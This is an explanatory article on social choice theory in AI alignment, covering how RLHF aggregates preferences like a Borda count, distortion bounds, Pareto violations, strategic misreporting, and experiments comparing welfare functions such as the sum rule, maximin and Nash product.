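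Suppose that 60% of people rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. But A is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select the Condorcet winner among the known problems with the Borda count.

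A supporter of the sum rule might welcome this failure because including C gives some indication of how strongly people feel. The 40% rank A and B two places apart, while the 60% rank them only one place apart. But the developer decides which outputs to include, and without C, A wins by 60 to 40.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is answering. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information raises utility by 10 units for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by 1 unit for everyone else. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons,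 so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

No other training method could reliably fix this using the same data. If people answer without mistakes, their answers would be the same if the information raised poor students' utility by 1 unit and lowered everyone else's by 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. They also show that pooled training does recover it if people's differences amount to random noise of the same size for every output, so the problem arises when some outputs divide people more than others do.

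Comparisons can at least help to detect such outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible scores to each output instead of one score. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the data given to the reward model did not show which criterion applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the output accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half and only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure correctly suggests that the combined data contain a conflict.

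An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of *jailbreak* prompts, which users write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Scoring each answer by the bottom end of its range of scores reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This resembles maximin because an answer needs a good score from whoever likes it least, though the method doesn't identify who that is.

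### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a training method can do by its *distortion*. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the best possible average utility.

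They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of people answering grows without limit, and that each person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. When β is 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that β is 5 and that about 2.5% of people value one output, a, at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The average utility of a is then 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others. The first group almost always picks a, while the rest are nearly indifferent, so a wins half of its comparisons with every other output, and the other outputs also tie with one another. If each person answers only once, the data can't distinguish a from the others, and with many outputs a guess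 will nearly always miss it.

This example gives a ratio of about 2.5. In general, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With more comparisons per person, the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an output that loses to every other.

One rival to RLHF achieves this limit. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. To see why this works when β is 5, we can use the fact that a person's chance of picking x over y exceeds ½ by at most

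1.25·u(x) − 0.493·u(y).

Averaging over people turns u(x) and u(y) into average utilities. Let N be the average utility of the NLHF policy and M the highest any policy can achieve. Since the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, 1.25·N − 0.493·M can't be negative. So M is at most 2.53 times N.

RLHF does worse, especially when developers require the trained model to stay close to the pretrained one, as they usually do. The table gives the distortion for large β:

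| Method | Free to choose any output | Must stay close to the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

An example with three outputs shows what goes wrong in the last case. Let β be 5 again. Almost everyone values a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, but 2.5% of people value only b, at 1. Then b beats c in 3.1% of comparisons, and a beats c in only 3.0%, so training gives b a higher reward than a if nearly all the comparisons involve c. Now suppose the pretrained model almost never produces c, and the trained model has to stay so close to the pretrained model that it almost never produces c either. The trained model will then produce b, which has an average utility of 0.025, instead of a, which has 0.195. In a similar example with β equal to 10, the average utility of a is more than 600 times that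 of b.

This result depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They find that if some pairs of outputs appear together more often than others, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β. They apply this finding to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often.

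NLHF doesn't implement the sum rule, though. It also picks A in the example where A wins 51% of comparisons. Its advantage is that its worst case is less bad, which matters only to someone who already wants to maximise average utility and accepts that utilities between 0 and 1 mean the same for everyone.

### Violations of the Pareto principle

A weaker requirement is that a reward function respect unanimous preferences. A function that can assign any score to each output meets this requirement. When everyone prefers x to y, x does at least as well as y against every other output and also beats y, so x has a higher Borda count.

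Real reward models calculate each output's score from its features, so they can't set each score separately. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that, as a result, a *linear* reward function, which is a weighted sum of an output's features, can rank y above x although everybody prefers x. This can happen even when each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem using a single voter. Suppose that her utility is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second feature, and that there are three outputs:

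| Output | Features | Her utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

She prefers c to b, but the reward function ranks b higher if training limits the overall size of the weights. The output a is far from the other two, so giving a a large lead improves the fit most, and the best way to do that is to put almost all the weight on the first feature. This leaves too little weight to get the small difference between b and c right. With several voters, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights fit badly wherever voters disagree, which keeps the weights small.

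A more flexible reward function can still violate the Pareto principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their examples become more contrived as the function becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree 3, for instance, requires 14 outputs in carefully chosen positions. These results therefore don't show that violations are common.

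Changing the data helps more. If the differences between compared outputs are spread evenly across all directions and are all the same size, a linear reward function respects the Pareto principle, given some further assumptions. The reward function can still contradict the majority, even when majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

These violations matter more when there are few voters, because thousands of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as the voters, since some developers have annotators judge outputs by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless. With three voters, unanimity is common, and giving the higher reward to a response that is worse on all three principles would be a serious fault.

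### Voting rules for other welfare functions

If people rank all the options instead of comparing two at a time, we can choose a voting rule to suit the welfare function. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) works out the best rule for each welfare function in the power family, assuming that people's utilities are independent of one another and that no option is likely to be more popular than the rest.

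With many voters, the best rule then awards points by rank. The points for kth place are the average of g(u) for a person's kth favourite, where g is the function that the welfare function adds up. For the sum rule, this is the average utility of a kth favourite, and for the Nash product, it is the average of the logarithm. If there are five options and utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rescaling the points to run from 1 to 0 gives:

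| Welfare function | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nash product | 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0 |

The first row is the Borda count. The second gives almost half a point for fourth place, because a very low utility greatly reduces the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the best rule approaches one that gives a full point for every place but the last, provided that utilities can't come arbitrarily close to zero.

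So pooled RLHF, which ranks outputs as the Borda count does, suits the sum rule well in this setting. This is consistent with its high distortion, because distortion describes the worst population rather than a typical one. But a developer who prefers the Nash product can't calculate the second row's points from pooled comparisons, because the points depend on where each person ranks an output and pooled comparisons contain only win rates.

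Armstrong and Mattei also simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 options. Each standard scoring rule fell well short of the best one for some values of p. When they placed voters and options at random in a space, so that voters near each other had similar tastes, the best points often followed quite different patterns from those in the theory. Real people's tastes also tend to cluster, so the table's exact numbers are less reliable than the general lesson that the points should depend on the welfare function.

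### When honesty doesn't pay

So far, we have assumed that everyone answers honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. When 60% ranked A over B over C and 40% ranked B over C over A, B had the highest count. If just over a third of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below A's 60%, and A wins.

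People can also exaggerate by answering too consistently. In the example where A won 51% of comparisons, B's supporters sometimes picked A by mistake or out of indifference. If they pick B every time, A's share falls to 49%, and B wins. If A's supporters also pick A every time, A wins 60% of comparisons. The answers then contain no information about how strongly anyone feels, and that information was the only reason to hope they could guide a sum of utilities.

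A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result she likes better by misreporting. Scoring rules that pick the option with the most points are not strategyproof, as Armstrong and Mattei note, but they become so if we draw the winner at random with probabilities proportional to the points. Under the same assumptions about utilities, the best of these random rules is the same for the whole power family. It gives points only for first place, which amounts to choosing a person at random and picking her favorite option, a method economists call *random dictatorship*. In the simulations, random rules achieved much less of the possible gain in welfare than the versions that pick the option with the most points.

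### The impact of a model as a single vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) bring the sum rule and strategyproof rules into one framework in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features and that we know which questions the model will get.

Suppose an assistant faces two questions equally often and has two possible answers to each. For the first question, answer 1 is one unit longer than answer 2. For the second, answer 1 is one unit more formal. Ada's weights on length and formality are 3 and 1. Ben's are −1 and 2, so he prefers shorter answers.

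For each question, we take the difference in features between the two answers and multiply it by the model's chance of giving answer 1, minus ½. Averaging over questions gives the model's *impact*,

ψ = average of (chance of answer 1 − ½) × (feature difference).

If the assistant always gives answer 1 to both questions, its impact is (¼, ¼). To find how much a person gains compared with an assistant that tosses a coin, we multiply each of her weights by the matching number in the impact and add the results, so Ada gains 3 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 1. The impact is all we need to know about a model to work out how well off it makes each person.

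The possible impacts form a solid with flat faces, much like the policies in Alamdari and colleagues' work. In this example, it is a square that runs from −¼ to ¼ in each direction. Maximising total utility is a linear problem. We add up everyone's weights and find the point of the solid furthest in the direction of their sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact inside the solid corresponds to a setting of the model's parameters, and that those on the surface can be approached as closely as we like.

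Ada's and Ben's weights add up to (2, 3), so the sum rule always gives answer 1. But Ben can change this by claiming that his weights are −4 and 2:

| Rule | Impact | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, both honest | ¼, ¼ | 1 | ¼ | 1¼ |
| Sum rule, Ben exaggerates | −¼, ¼ | −½ | ¾ | ¼ |
| Random dictatorship | 0, ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

Ben triples his gain by exaggerating and makes Ada worse off than a coin toss would. A random dictatorship uses Ada's ideal assistant half the time and Ben's the other half. Under this rule, Ben can't gain by exaggerating his dislike of long answers, because that doesn't change his ideal assistant. But even when both are honest, the rule achieves only 60% of the sum rule's total.

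Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules called *voting by issues*. The group votes on each question separately, using any method under which a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A majority vote on every question is one such rule. Each person can influence a question only through her vote on it, so she does best by voting for the answer she prefers. Reporting her true weights casts all these votes correctly. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1977 result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that leaves only random dictatorship when people may have any preferences over outcomes, so the other rules depend on the assumption that utilities are linear.

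A group doesn't need a separate model for each member to carry out a random dictatorship. A single model that randomises its answers can give each member the same average utility as a random dictatorship would, or come as close as we like. Pooled RLHF already has the same effect as putting each question to a random annotator, provided the training questions match those the model will face. This is strategyproof if the annotators answer without noise, but if their answers are noisy, any annotator can gain by answering more decisively than she feels.

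Pooled training can be strategyproof even though the Borda count isn't, because the model here keeps choosing between two answers at random, with the probabilities it learned. If a developer instead trains the model to produce whatever has the highest reward, it produces the Borda winner, and people have the incentive to misrank B and C.

Requiring strategyproofness can reduce total utility by an arbitrarily large factor. In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible total utility. This happens when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else mildly wants the opposite, as with the Pell Grant.

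Someone who worries more about such minorities than about lying can maximise total utility subject to a minimum for each person. A minimum is also a linear condition on the impact, so the problem stays easy to solve. The solution also maximises a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their minimum get extra weight. But this method relies on honest reports, since anyone can ask for more by claiming that she would be badly harmed.

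### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four existing sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which organisation should receive a donation. In the third, 2,387 annotators chose between language model responses. The fourth comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car should spare. The researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's choices.

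In the table, the majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. A margin of 0.66, for example, means a split of 83% to 17%. The last two columns compare how well linear and quadratic utilities predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them:

| Choices | Total utility lost under random dictatorship | Majority margin | Choices per person | Accuracy: linear, quadratic | Log loss: linear, quadratic |
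|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 | 480 | 87.8%, 89.1% | 0.285, 0.263 |
| Model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 57 | 74.5%, 77.3% | 0.512, 0.544 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 45 | 79.5%, 77.6% | 0.447, 0.542 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 69 | 60.1%, 58.6% | 1.005, 2.024 |

The losses are much smaller than the worst case, and they are smaller still where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but gave them different weights. Even so, a sixth to two fifths of the possible gain is a lot to lose unless lying is a serious threat.

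With the model responses, the sum rule, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a minimum for each person protected them, but the higher the minimum, the more the average fell. A few people accounted for most of this drop.

These totals also treat consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences, so they may give careful annotators more weight than careless ones. Another reason to doubt the Moral Machine figures is that the fitted utilities had a much worse log loss than the 0.693 someone would score by giving every option a 50% chance. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so the estimated weights must contain a lot of noise, which can make people look more divided than they are.

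Wojtowicz and colleagues used the quadratic model to test their assumption that utilities are linear. The quadratic model adds the square of each feature so, for example, each extra year of life for a kidney patient can count for less than the one before. In the kidney data, it predicted choices better than the linear model for 56 of the 77 people tested. On questions that people had already answered once, it was right 92.5% of the time, against 89.9% for the linear one. No model of an individual could have exceeded 93.1%, because people sometimes changed their answers.

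In the other three sets, the quadratic model had higher log loss. This is weak evidence that utilities in those sets are linear, because 45 to 69 choices are few for estimating so many extra weights. The kidney data are the only good test of the four, and the quadratic model did better on them.

The more important question is whether assuming linear utilities leads to bad decisions, and here the assumption did well. If people's utilities are really quadratic, a planner who maximises total utility under the linear assumption loses 1.1% of it in the kidney data and at most 4.0% in the other datasets. The assumption is less reliable for working out who gains and who loses. For the model responses, individual welfare under the linear and quadratic utility models had a correlation of only 0.79. Both utility models also describe each response by the same 15 features, so this test can't detect anything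 else that annotators care about.

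## What happened when AI systems were given explicit welfare functions

Giving an AI system a welfare function tests both the function and the numbers that represent people's utilities. If the system treats someone badly, either could be the cause. We can learn much about the functions only from studies that compare several of them using the same utilities, and most studies so far have compared something else.

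### Choosing a statement for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a system to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, who wrote short opinions on political questions in groups of four or five. The system then worked in three steps:

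1. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person had written.
3. A welfare function from the power family combined these predictions, and the system chose the candidate with the highest welfare.

The participants then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale. The main version of the system used the average of people's predicted agreement as its welfare function. Participants preferred its statements to those of language models guided only by a prompt more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. It also did better than a version without the final selection step, so predicting and combining people's agreement helped.

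In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared several welfare functions and found that the choice made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating in a group. So choosing the statement with the highest predicted minimum rating didn't reliably make the least satisfied person happier.

One possible reason is that the 16 candidates were too similar. They all came from a model trained to write for the whole group, and the same candidate may often have had both the highest average and the highest minimum. Another is that maximin compares scores across people, but the reward model learned to predict which of two statements the same person would rate higher. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes none of these predictions, so the training data doesn't set a common zero point for different people's scores.

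Suppose the predicted scores for Ada, Ben and Cleo are (5, 5, 2) for one statement and (4, 4, 3) for another. The sum rule picks the first and maximin picks the second. If we add 3 to both of Cleo's scores, they fit her ratings equally well, but the profiles become (5, 5, 5) and (4, 4, 6), and maximin now picks the first, as the sum rule still does. The sum rule also needs a common scale, though, and Bakker and colleagues say they assume comparable preferences for simplicity.

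One of the statements shows how using the average can favour the majority. Two of three people thought speed limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The system's statement described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near schools. In response to the third person's concerns, it proposed more education about how fast driving affects pollution. The statements did still depend on what people wrote, since people were more likely to disagree with the result when the researchers had secretly left out their opinion.

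The Habermas Machine, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, combines people's rankings instead of adding up their predicted agreement. Its reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, and it combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule. This rule selects any candidate that beats every other by a majority. If majorities form a cycle, it compares candidates by the strongest chain of majority wins between them. In the example above, the first statement wins by two to one, whatever constant we add to Cleo's scores.

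Rankings do not require a common zero or scale, but a system that uses them cannot take into account that Cleo dislikes a statement far more than Ada and Ben like it. Arrow's theorem also applies, and the Schulze method violates his fourth condition. These drawbacks may be acceptable when the scores come from comparisons, since their levels were never reliable.

### One reward function or several

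Ordinary RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't work for a population whose groups have different preferences.

Suppose 80% of the answers come from a group that picks output x over y 90% of the time, and the rest come from a group that picks x only 10% of the time. In the pooled answers, x wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

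of comparisons, and a single reward function will reproduce this figure. It is 16 percentage points away from the majority's preferences but 64 points away from the minority's. In general, each group's error is the difference between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much worse a model trained on the pooled reward serves a group than a model trained for that group alone. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

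This is a good argument against pooling, but it doesn't favour any particular welfare function, since maximising the sum of separate rewards would also avoid the pooling error. If Ada and Ben want different things, any single model for both will serve Ada less well than a model made just for her, even if the developer knows both of their reward functions perfectly.

Chakraborty and colleagues chose maximin. Their method starts with several reward functions and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains her answers. It then refits each function to its own annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward. Because the reward functions are learned from comparisons, this step also needs a zero point for each group, which the data don't supply.

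In a small experiment with the model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long. The maximin version produced reviews that were both short and positive. But the two preferences conflict little, because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model, for three different pairs of groups:

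| Training | First pair: groups A, B | Second pair: groups A, B | Third pair: groups A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on separate rewards | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, A ten times as large as B | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The last row shows the harm to minorities, since group B would have been better off with the original model in all three pairs. But the fairest comparison for maximin is with the middle row, because the separate reward functions also came from groups of equal size. Maximin's advantage there is mostly one to three points, while each win rate has a standard error of about seven points because there were only 50 test prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't try any other welfare function on the separate rewards in these comparisons,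 so the benefit could come entirely from giving each group its own reward function.

### Learning each party's reward

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how much data a developer needs to keep people's rewards separate and then apply a welfare function. They assume that the developer knows which party gave each answer, where a party can be one person or a group with a shared interest. They start with an example in which half the population values three outputs at (1, ½, 0) and the other half values them at (0, ½, 1):

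| Output | First half | Second half | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | **¼** | **½** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In pooled comparisons, all three outputs tie, so a single reward function can't identify B as the compromise. With separate rewards, maximizing either the product or the minimum selects B, but the sum still ranks all three equally, so the choice of welfare function also matters here. If the model may choose at random, tossing a coin between A and C gives both halves the same expected reward as B, and only someone who cares about the outcome of each toss will prefer B. In this part of their work, Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt.

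Their method has two stages. The first estimates each party's reward function as a weighted sum of an output's features. With a thousand features, a few hundred comparisons from one party would be too few to estimate its weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that every party's weights are a mixture of a few common patterns. They can then use all the parties' data to estimate the patterns, and need each party's own data only to estimate how much of each pattern is in its weights.

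The second stage is *pessimistic*. For each policy, it calculates welfare under the least favourable reward functions consistent with the data, then picks the policy whose worst-case welfare is highest. Suppose one answer's value to Ada is between 4.5 and 5.5, and another's is between 2 and 10 because the data contain few answers like it. The second has the higher midpoint, but the method compares the lower bounds, 4.5 and 2, and prefers the first.

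Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by no more than a constant times

C · √[(r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the number of common patterns. C is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the best policy would give. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. With 1,000 features, 3 patterns and 100 parties, and ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing the patterns replaces a 1,000 under the square root with 99.

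The same limit applies whether the developer maximises the average, the minimum or the Nash objective, which Zhong and colleagues define as the geometric mean. These guarantees therefore give a developer no statistical reason to prefer one welfare function to another. But the guarantee for the Nash objective depends on a constant that the developer has to choose. The geometric mean needs positive rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to all of them. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the constant can't be estimated from the data, and they acknowledge that different choices can lead to different policies.

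To see how, suppose the compromise B is worth only 0.45 to each half of the population:

| Constant added to every reward | Product for A or C | Product for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 | 1.95 × 1.95 = **3.80** |
| 3 | 4 × 3 = **12** | 3.45 × 3.45 = 11.90 |

With the smaller constant, the product selects the compromise, but with the larger one, it gives one side everything and the other nothing. This is the same problem as choosing an origin. The constant doesn't change which policy the sum or the minimum selects, as long as it is the same for everyone. Ranking policies by volume, as Alamdari and colleagues do, avoids having to choose a constant.

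Some preferences don't fit any reward function, such as when a party prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' margins of preference and then choose a policy much as NLHF does. They prove that such a policy rarely gives an answer when every party prefers the same alternative to it. However, the proof assumes that each party's preferences are transitive, so it doesn't cover cycles like the one above.

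A simulation tested the reward-based method with 24 parties in three groups, three prompts and nine possible answers to each. Half the parties gave twice as many comparisons as the rest. Maximising the Nash objective on separate rewards did better than maximising a single pooled reward at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The pooled method's loss remained substantial even with plenty of data and equal weight for every party, because one reward function couldn't represent all three groups.

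The policy that maximised the Nash objective also did better than the pooled one on both the average and the minimum. This suggests that keeping the parties' preferences separate matters more than picking the right welfare function, at least when the groups differ as sharply as the researchers made them. The method relies on honest answers, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that parties can gain by misreporting.

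### Taking the past into account

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system maximising the Nash product often needs to remember whom it has already benefited, while one maximising the sum does not. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household every week should probably remember whose favourite it bought last time.

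Suppose a delivery robot has brought Ada nine parcels and Ben one, and its next trip can bring two parcels to Ada or one to Ben. Maximising the sum of their parcels sends the robot to Ada, for a total of 12 rather than 11. It would still do so if Ada had received one parcel and Ben nine, because past deliveries add the same amount to both options. For the same reason, the sum rule's choice does not depend on where the zero of each person's utility scale is set. Maximising the product sends the robot to Ben, because 9 × 2 = 18 is more than 11 × 1 = 11. If the past totals were swapped, it would send the robot to Ada, by 27 to 10.

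Fan and colleagues give an example in which a system scores much worse if it forgets past rewards. One of n people, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The system then gives 1 to everyone except one person of its choice. If it remembers who received the first reward, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it acts only on the current situation, which looks the same whoever received the first reward, it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone ends up with nothing and the geometric mean is 0. Its expected score is therefore 1/n, which with ten people is 10% of the best possible score. The total reward is n in every case, so the sum rule would score both systems equally.

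The result depends on calculating the product for each run and then averaging over runs. If we average each person's reward first, a system without memory can do just as well by leaving out someone at random, because everyone's expected reward is then exactly 1. Fan and colleagues average last because they don't want to call a system fair if it is unfair every time it runs. Like Adler and Sanchirico, they judge outcomes rather than prospects.

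Averaging last also makes the best policy much harder to find. Handing out one indivisible good at each step is a special case of this problem, and no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the largest product for such goods unless P = NP. If we average first, an efficient method exists.

Fan and colleagues therefore use an approximate method based on *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Their version estimates future reward separately for each person, adds what that person has already received, and chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare. They prove that the estimates converge as learning continues, but not that the resulting policy is the best one.

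The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxi that carried passengers on several routes, with each route counted as one "person". The method achieved the highest Nash score and the second-highest total reward. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards gave the highest total but the lowest Nash score, because the taxi served only the easy routes. This happened even though the researchers had searched for the weights that would give the best Nash score. A taxi that served each route in turn for 227 steps did almost as well as the new method, but taking turns worked less well in a second test, where a robot collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random places.

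In the second test, the researchers also raised the value of a sword to 50. The system that maximised a weighted sum switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the one that maximised the product collected roughly the same mix as before. Independence of scale predicts this result, though the property doesn't hold exactly here because the researchers added a small constant to each reward to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

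Fan and colleagues set the rewards themselves, so estimation error can't explain these results. Among these studies, theirs gives the clearest evidence that the choice of welfare function can change what a system does. The taxi had to neglect some routes to maximise total reward, whereas Bakker's 16 statements may not have offered a comparable choice.

### Whose preferences to record accurately

Asking people to compare outputs is expensive, so developers sometimes use a language model to predict each person's answers. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to decide which people's predicted answers to replace with real ones.

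A person's utility is defined as 1 minus the average squared error in the answers recorded for her. If the model assigns probability 0.7 to her choosing x and she does choose x, the squared error is 0.09. A real answer has no error. The developer can collect real answers to 20% of the questions and chooses which ones to collect so as to maximise a weighted sum from the power family of welfare functions.

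For each possible question, the method estimates how much error a real answer would remove by comparing the guess with the predictions of three other language models. It then multiplies this figure by the person's weight and by

(U + 0.5)^(p−1),

where U is her current utility. The method picks the question with the highest result, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this simple procedure finds the best set of questions, given the estimates.

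With p = 1, everyone's errors count equally. With p = −5, removing the same amount of error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. Without the added 0.5, it would count about 4.5 times as much, so the constant also affects how much priority the worst-off get.

The main experiments used simulated people with synthetic preferences. In some versions, a randomly chosen tenth of them, the target group, had double weight. The results for the African dataset show the average utility in percent:

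| How the developer chose 20% of the answers | Everyone | Worst-off 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare function, p = 1, equal weights | **90.4** | **87.5** | 90.4 |
| Welfare function, p = −5, double weight for target group | 90.2 | 87.1 | **94.4** |

Doubling the target group's weight had a clear effect, but changing p did not. With equal weights, moving from p = 1 to p = −5 raised the utility of the worst-off by less than 0.3 percentage points in all four main datasets. Under p = 1, the method already chooses the answers that remove the most error, and people with inaccurate guesses have more error to remove.

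The differences became even smaller after training. Ding and colleagues trained a language model on each set of answers and tested how well it predicted people's choices in new comparisons. In the two datasets where they tried four combinations of p and weights, the results differed by at most 0.13 points. The new method improved results by at least 0.37 points over choosing answers at random or choosing those the model was least sure about. Real answers to 20% of the questions gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement that answers to all of them would have given.

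So estimating where the errors were mattered more than the welfare function, much as in Bakker's and Zhong's experiments. Ding and colleagues also had 13 human raters rank answers by how well they suited the simulated people. The new method did better than random choice, though the raters were judging what someone else would like.

Calling accuracy a utility can be misleading here, because a developer may record Ben's preferences perfectly and then train a model that ignores them. Using any of the rules in this field requires accurate records, but those records don't determine how to weigh Ben's wishes against Ada's.

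### Which rule language models follow

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how 20 language models distributed work when they were free to choose and had not been given a welfare function. The recipients were 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, and the work consisted of 63 sequences of 50 questions, mostly about mathematics or facts. After each attempt, the model assigning the work saw whether the answer was right and how efficient and equal its choices had been so far.

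Shi and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, and equality by 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient received. The overall score is the product of the two. They compared the models with some simple rules:

| Who assigned the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
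| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High (worst of the 20) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Always one of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

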